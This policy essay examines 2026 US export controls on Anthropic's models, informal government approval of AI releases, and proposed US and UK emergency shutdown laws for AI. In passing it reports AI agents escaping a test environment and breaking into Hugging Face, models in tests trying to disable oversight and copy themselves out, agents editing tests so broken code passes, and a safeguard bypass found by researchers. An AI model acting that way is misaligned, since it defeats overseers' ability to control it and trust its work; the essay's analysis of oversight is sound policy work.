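Anthropic could apply for a licence, ask Commerce to reconsider, or go to court. Commerce, which had issued the order, would decide the first two requests, and it had published no criteria for granting either. A court challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency. Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company complied and negotiated instead.

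Trump had not declared an emergency, so even the weak limits of the National Emergencies Act did not apply. The order needed no yearly renewal, and no member of Congress could force a vote on ending it. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. In the letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had skipped a notice procedure that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology.

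On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal court to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Congress must clearly authorize such a large power, citing the Supreme Court's February tariff decision. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Legion's law firm. The judge therefore did not decide whether the order was lawful, and Commerce can rely on the same legal theory again.

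### Approval for GPT-5.6

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The department's spokesman said it had "worked diligently" to keep America ahead while protecting security, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

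OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead announced a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", saying that the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news". The government cleared the model for general release less than two weeks later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had turned out to be a mandatory system of prior approval.

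The administration has described its own role inconsistently. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases, a statement that is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post. Kessler was more candid at the House hearing, where he said developers now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order.

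### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it within days of that date and kept it secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But officials could have kept the test questions secret while publishing who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before Fable launched.

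On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", the term Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

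Trump also said that about ten people would oversee the arrangement, roughly the size of the council that Hamilton distrusted. A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty, and it apparently chooses its own auditor, as AI companies in Illinois will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the White House that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

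The government kept its control over releases after the accord, and Commerce could still send another letter. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials still would not disclose the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released more capable models by December, but the public cannot see what standard the government applied to them.

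### The administration's quarrel with Anthropic

The June order is harder to judge because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, the company it concerned. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused to loosen those terms. Pentagon officials threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a far stronger use of that law than Biden's. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be designated as one. A court temporarily blocked these sanctions, according to EFF, which considers them illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public stand. The legal fight was still going on when Lutnick's letter arrived.

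Two things suggest that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic was not a special case, as Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Officials who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to restrict OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon. However, Anthropic was threatened with prosecution, while OpenAI received only a request. That difference could reflect hostility toward Anthropic or, as Sacks maintains, the company's refusal of a request before the threat. OpenAI also knew by then what might happen to a company that refused.

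Officials could have had both a real security concern and a grudge, and outsiders may never learn how much each contributed. A written standard would make their motives less important, because a judge could decide whether the model met the standard, which is easier than finding out why a cabinet member signed a letter.

### Arguments for and against a licence

The administration's critics disagree about what should replace the present system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes Trump on most things, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president holding such a power alone and in secret. A president could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and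 leave out the Democratic one, without having to disclose it. The Center wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

Anthropic holds a similar position. Days before the letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its 12 June statement, the company repeated that it wanted a statute to grant such a power.

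Heath, who wrote before the shutdown, is less concerned with whether the government regulates AI than with who gains from how it does so. He argues that the administration rules through "chokepoints", places in a market where whoever controls access can reward friends and punish enemies. A voluntary framework suits this approach because large companies would willingly join it. They would help write the rules, become trusted partners, and keep smaller competitors waiting to get in. Within a day of the June order, a law firm was advising companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status.

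Over the following weeks, officials began to choose who could use new models, which supports Heath's point about access. His expectation of a comfortable partnership fits the events less well. Anthropic was as much an insider as any AI company and had spent two years on joint testing with the government, yet it lost its best product overnight. A chokepoint can hurt large companies too, so they may come to prefer a statute.

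The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both the controls and the way officials applied them. It argues that export controls work on physical goods, which have serial numbers and sit in warehouses that inspectors can visit. Nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable a question and emailing the answer abroad. All software has flaws, so a government that may withdraw a model whenever somebody finds a flaw can withdraw any model. R Street also warns that future presidents will inherit the method. These arguments are persuasive against using export law, which suits chatbots badly, but less so against every kind of licence, because a statute written for AI could regulate release directly, regardless of where the user comes from.

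### What the speed achieved and what it cost

The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, faster than any legislature could have. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and quick warning of new jailbreaks, and it might have offered less without the order. But according to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, so the new filter may have added little.

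The shutdown may also have given agencies time to protect their computers. The June order required them to make this a priority within 30 days, by 2 July, and Fable returned on 1 July. This timing fits the official's account of why the model had to stay offline. However, the clearinghouse for sharing and repairing software flaws, due by the same date, opened only in mid-July. If Fable's return depended on stronger defences, the government lifted the controls before meeting that condition.

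Customers worldwide lost access to the models for 18 days. Legion told the court that the loss threatened its survival. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the ban hurt people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks that Europeans should not read the order as a weapon aimed at them, whether or not it was proportionate. That may not reassure European hospitals and banks, which have now seen that an American official can switch off their software without notice.

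The calculation from the first section helps separate the case for speed from the case for skipping the checks. Suppose the evidence was weak enough to make a mistake as likely as not, and a mistaken shutdown of a few weeks does 20 units of harm. Acting at once is then better than a three-day check only if waiting those three days would do more than 10 units of harm (0.5 × 20). Waiting might have done that much harm if Fable really worked as a cyber weapon, but almost none if Haiku could do the same things.

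Rasser, a national-security analyst, proposes a procedure of about that length. A government agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then order a temporary restriction. Courts could review the order, and it would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days. He argues that three days are enough because the agency would be testing one claim against results it already had from reviewing the model before release. In June, such a check would have run from Friday evening to Monday evening. If it had confirmed Anthropic's account, nobody would have lost access.

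Such an agency needs staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had done more than 40 evaluations, but Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The center also reports to the commerce secretary, who signed the letter.

The reversal probability looks higher for the order than for the power behind it. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, faster than most of the emergency measures described earlier. But the government's influence over releases grew while the order was in force, and it continued afterwards through requests, an unpublished framework and the threat of another letter. Much the same happened in Hungary, where the government's added power outlasted the first COVID-19 emergency.

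Control over releases also doesn't prevent accidents inside a company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. No customers were involved, so requiring a licence to serve customers would not have prevented the break-in.

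## Proposed laws for emergency shutdown of AI systems

A legislature can decide before a crisis who may switch off an AI system, on what evidence and for how long. American and British legislators tried to do this in 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Members of both houses of the British Parliament proposed a similar shutdown power in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

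The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites two recent events as reasons for the American bill. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked into another company, and the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to take Anthropic's models offline. The bill's wording may not cover either event.

### Who the American bill covers

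The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It binds any company that runs such a system, offers it through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much computing power before a bill with a dollar threshold applies. A threshold in operations, like the 10²⁶ in the draft Great American AI Act, covers more companies each year, because more of them can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper.

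The revenue test can also miss a laboratory that builds a very capable model but sells nothing, or keeps the model for its own researchers. Read literally, the test might even exclude the newest products, since a model released this year earned nothing last year. A court would probably count the company's revenue from all its large models, but the drafters could easily have made this explicit.

The homeland security secretary, working through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions of who and what the bill covers, including these thresholds, within 90 days of it becoming law and every year after that. This would let the law keep up with the technology without another vote in Congress. But the secretary would decide both which companies fall under the emergency power and when to use it.

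Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as a risk for breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The bill is unclear about whether they would have to suspend an account whenever the secretary asked. If so, the secretary could cut off an individual customer when there was no emergency.

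### What counts as an incident

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
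4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is so broad that it could include everyday failures, such as when a programmer asks an AI agent to repair some software and the agent instead edits the test so that the broken software passes. The agent has pursued a goal nobody intended. A secretary who wanted a covered incident could probably find one at any large developer. The main remaining limit is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

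The definition is narrow in that the incident must already have happened. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only when describing what companies must be able to do, not as grounds for an order.

The government would therefore have had trouble using this bill against Anthropic in June. Amazon's researchers had shown that they could get around Fable's safeguards, but nobody had reported any damage. A secretary could have argued that a model whose safeguards fail is out of its developer's control, but Anthropic could have answered that Amazon's work was structured testing, which the bill excludes.

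The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on the same day, mainly covers what happens before an incident. It comes from the part of their June draft on audits and safety frameworks, which set a much higher bar for catastrophic harm than the 10 deaths or $100 million in Lieu's bill. The two approaches would work better together, because an official deciding whether to shut down a model would benefit from an auditor's earlier findings, especially if the only other evidence came from the developer or one of its competitors.

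### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. All three work for the president, who can dismiss any of them, so the consultation adds no veto player in Tsebelis's sense.

The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, tell users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check this with an audit or inspection. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company earning $500 million a year from its models. But a company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might find the fine cheaper than obeying. The attorney general could also ask a judge to enforce the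 order, which would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

Two of the deadlines are too long for an emergency. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. A technical defect that would otherwise put a company in violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed when the government needed it might therefore have 30 days to repair it without penalty.

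The timetable for challenging an order is much tighter.

| Time since the order | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The order takes effect |
| Within 48 hours | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within 5 days of that request | The secretary must answer, and silence counts as refusal |
| Within 60 days | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

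A company that has just lost its main product would have two days to prepare its case, and would have to present it to the official who issued the order. Treating silence as refusal helps the company in one way, because the secretary cannot delay the case by not answering the request. But it also lets the secretary refuse without giving a reason, and the bill does not require anyone to show the company the evidence.

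The bill does not seem to require the company to ask the secretary first, so the company could go to court on the first day. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, although judges often defer to the government on national security. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and it lets only the company that received the order seek review. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Anthropic's models, would need another legal basis for a challenge.

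This is still more protection than Anthropic had in June. But the bill would not change the export law that the government used then, so a president who wanted to avoid the new procedure could use that law again.

The text introduced in the US House of Representatives also sets no end date for an order, whereas a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the action and the company, but has no deadline, and Congress does not have to vote. If the secretary kept a mistaken order in force and the court upheld it, Congress could end it only with a new law, which the president could veto.

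### An escape from a test

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They were clearly pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended, so the break-in looks like a loss of control, but it is harder to classify that way because it began in a test.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". Agents that have reached another company's computers have left that environment, so the exclusion for red-teaming should not protect OpenAI. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running, particularly as METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how it was scored. The government would answer that Hugging Face never agreed to take part. A judge would probably side with the government, because OpenAI's reading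 would excuse a company whenever its tests went badly enough wrong. Still, it would be better to settle the term's meaning before an emergency.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supports the bill partly because models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Developers need to look for such behaviour, and they would look less hard if finding it could get their product shut down, which is a good reason for some exclusion. The exclusion could cover only the test environment, so that anything an AI system did to a computer whose owner had not agreed to the test would count.

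### The British amendments

The British bill updates the country's cybersecurity rules for essential services and was not originally about AI. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and it reached the House of Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers were still unsure of its scope in August. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a change that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed only to find out whether the digital services the bill regulates included generative AI.

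Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed a shutdown power before the summer, with supporters from several parties. He worked on it with a campaign group that also backs Lieu's bill, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel argued that the harm from superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike".

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems it runs. To use these powers, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential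 services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister could act before the worst happened, but a small failure, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, would not be enough. The trigger covers both AI that acts on its own and people who use AI as a weapon.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could shut down | Large AI systems sold by high-revenue companies | Data centres and the AI systems they run |
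| Trigger | An incident has occurred, with or without harm | A network failure linked to AI poses a catastrophic risk |
| Practice | Companies must have the technical ability; no drills | Regular emergency drills and secure communication channels |
| Report to the legislature | No deadline | Within seven days, with reasons; the minister must try to arrange a debate in each house |
| Special route to court | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | High Court, for enforcement action |
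| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it |
| End date for an order | None | None |

The drills are the most useful difference, because a data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI company, and a rehearsal could show what else stops working when it shuts down. After an emergency shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening the data centre.

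The amendment's right to go to the High Court applies to the steps ministers may take when they believe an operator is breaking the rules, such as closing its premises. It does not expressly cover the original order to shut down. An operator could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review of that order, but British judges usually decide only whether such a decision was lawful, not whether it was right.

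The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the cutoff as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). That day members voted 255 to 77 against a proposal that the government publish a strategy for reducing that dependence, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords without Sobel's clause.

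### The British government's answer

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged essential infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but said Britain also needed to stop relying on foreign technology. Civo would profit from such a shift, though the events of June support his point.

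The Cabinet Office rejected the proposed AI kill switch in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence to come from the United States, also thought that switching off access would do little to protect anyone.

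Critics are right that Britain cannot stop an American company from building a dangerous model. Their objection is less convincing when the model runs in a British data centre, or when a British hospital depends on a model that has started to malfunction. In those cases, switching it off in Britain would help, regardless of what happened in the United States.

The government was already seeking a power that could have some of the same effects. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, proposed letting ministers order an energy company, for example, to disable or stop using a supplier's product. A minister would only have to consider that a risk to national security "could arise" and that the order was necessary and proportionate. Ministers could withhold their reasons and forbid the company to reveal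 that the order existed if they thought national security required it.

This power is narrower than a kill switch because it works through the customer and leaves the supplier's system running for everyone else. But it can be used without an emergency or catastrophic risk, and it could operate in secret. Sobel's amendment would at least have brought a minister before Parliament within a week. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) also reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

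In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) went further, promising to explore changes to the bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses. It warned that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment followed on 19 October that left the details to later regulations and consultation.

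*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) reports that that amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalize those that refuse. Smith complained that it arrived at the last stage for substantial changes, and that members would probably have one day, 26 October, to examine it. The bill had by then been before Parliament for more than eleven months, but this long procedure gave little protection because ministers added the most important AI provision at the end, leaving a week to consider it.

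By late October, the government was asking for powers to inspect and test AI systems instead of a general power to shut them down. If it gets those powers, a later minister who wants to shut down a system will at least have better evidence.

### Ackerman's escalator

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" for ending emergency powers. The executive can act alone for only a week or two, until the legislature has had time to meet and vote. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for about two months. The next renewal needs 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

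The table shows how this would apply to an order to shut down an AI system if the secretary issued the order on 1 March, the first period lasted two weeks, and all 100 members of the chamber voted.

| To keep the order in force until | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | None | None |
| 15 May | 51 | 50 |
| 15 July | 60 | 41 |
| 15 September | 70 | 31 |
| 15 November, and every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

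An American president can now keep a national emergency in force with the support of 34 senators. Under the escalator, each extension would require a larger majority, until the president needed 80 senators. The required support would grow as it became harder to claim that there had been no time to consult.

With a two-week limit, the controls on Anthropic's models would have expired on 26 June unless Congress had voted to continue them. The four House members who sent the commerce secretary twelve questions would have had much more leverage, because he would have needed votes to extend the controls. Ackerman also proposes giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, which would make it harder to withhold information from legislators, as happened with the Patriot Act.

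The escalator also makes quick action easier to justify, because it raises the reversal probability and so lowers the threshold in the earlier calculation.

A French vote provides a rough test of Ackerman's proposal, which requires 70 percent approval for the third renewal of a state of emergency. In May 2016 the National Assembly approved the third extension of France's state of emergency by 46 votes to 20, or 69.7 percent. Under Ackerman's rule, the extension would have failed by one vote and the emergency would have lapsed. The government would no doubt have brought more members to the chamber if it had needed them, but it would have had to persuade them to come.

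### Objections to the escalator

Ackerman's escalator offers little protection when everyone is frightened. The first French extension passed almost unanimously, and Hitler's Enabling Act got about 83 percent of the votes cast, enough to meet Ackerman's highest threshold. The escalator works only if some members are willing and able to vote no a few months later.

A more specific problem is that an AI model does not become safer with time. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in March probably still can in November, and 21 senators could then put it back on sale. The developer would have a great deal of money to spend on persuading them, and any 21 senators could demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

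Ackerman would answer that Congress has had eight months to pass an ordinary law. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so after the second renewal, passing a law becomes easier than prolonging the emergency. This answer is reasonable where Congress can legislate, but given its record on AI, eight months may not be enough.

The escalator may be too slow for the company, however. A terrorism emergency can last for months without ruining most people, but a developer could lose its customers to a competitor before the second vote. An order against a single company probably needs shorter periods between votes, and compensation if the order was mistaken.

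Governments can also bypass a strict rule. South Africa's constitution has a milder escalator, in which a state of emergency lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and later ones need 60 percent. For COVID-19, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures a month at a time without a vote, and it did so for about two years. An American president could similarly avoid an escalator by using export controls, unless Congress made the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model. The secretary could also restart the clock by issuing a new order against a slightly different version of the model, unless the law barred this, as the ARTICLE ONE Act would for national emergencies.

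If an escalator is set by ordinary statute, a later majority that found the 80 percent rule inconvenient could repeal it with the president's signature. In 2025 the House avoided a vote on tariffs just by changing how it counted days.

### Whether to have the power ready

The best argument for preparing is that a government's order to shut down a model achieves nothing if the company has never built a way to do it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports Lieu's bill, points out that no law requires developers to have one. Engineers need time to build and test an off switch, and hospitals that use the model need time to arrange a backup.

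Legislators can also write a fairer procedure before they know which company it will affect or who will be president. Without one, officials may stretch a law meant for something else, as they did in June. Supporters of the bill can also claim public backing. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed way to shut their systems down. The question did not cover who should be allowed to order a shutdown.

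However, officials tend to use powers that are easy to use, as Bjørnskov and Voigt found with emergency provisions in constitutions. A secretary with this power might not even need to issue an order. If a company knows that an official can stop its sales overnight, it may agree to requests that have nothing to do with safety and that no court reviews.

Shutting a system down can also do harm. The American bill would require the secretary to consider possible damage to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but not when issuing an order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident. As hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI, a mistaken shutdown could hurt more people than the fault that prompted it, so the option-value calculation will have to include a larger loss from mistaken shutdowns every year.

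An enemy could also try to trigger a shutdown, and a secure channel for turning off every large AI system in a country would be a very attractive target. During the June debate in the Commons, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered that a remote kill switch might disable hundreds of their Chinese-made buses. An AI shutdown system would also not stop a dangerous model that had already copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, or one that anyone could download.

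Lieu's bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If he reintroduces it, he could separate the requirement that companies build and test an off switch from the power to order a shutdown. The requirement takes time to put into effect, and Congress could correct most mistakes in it later. The shutdown power is harder to take back, and would need an end date and a vote.
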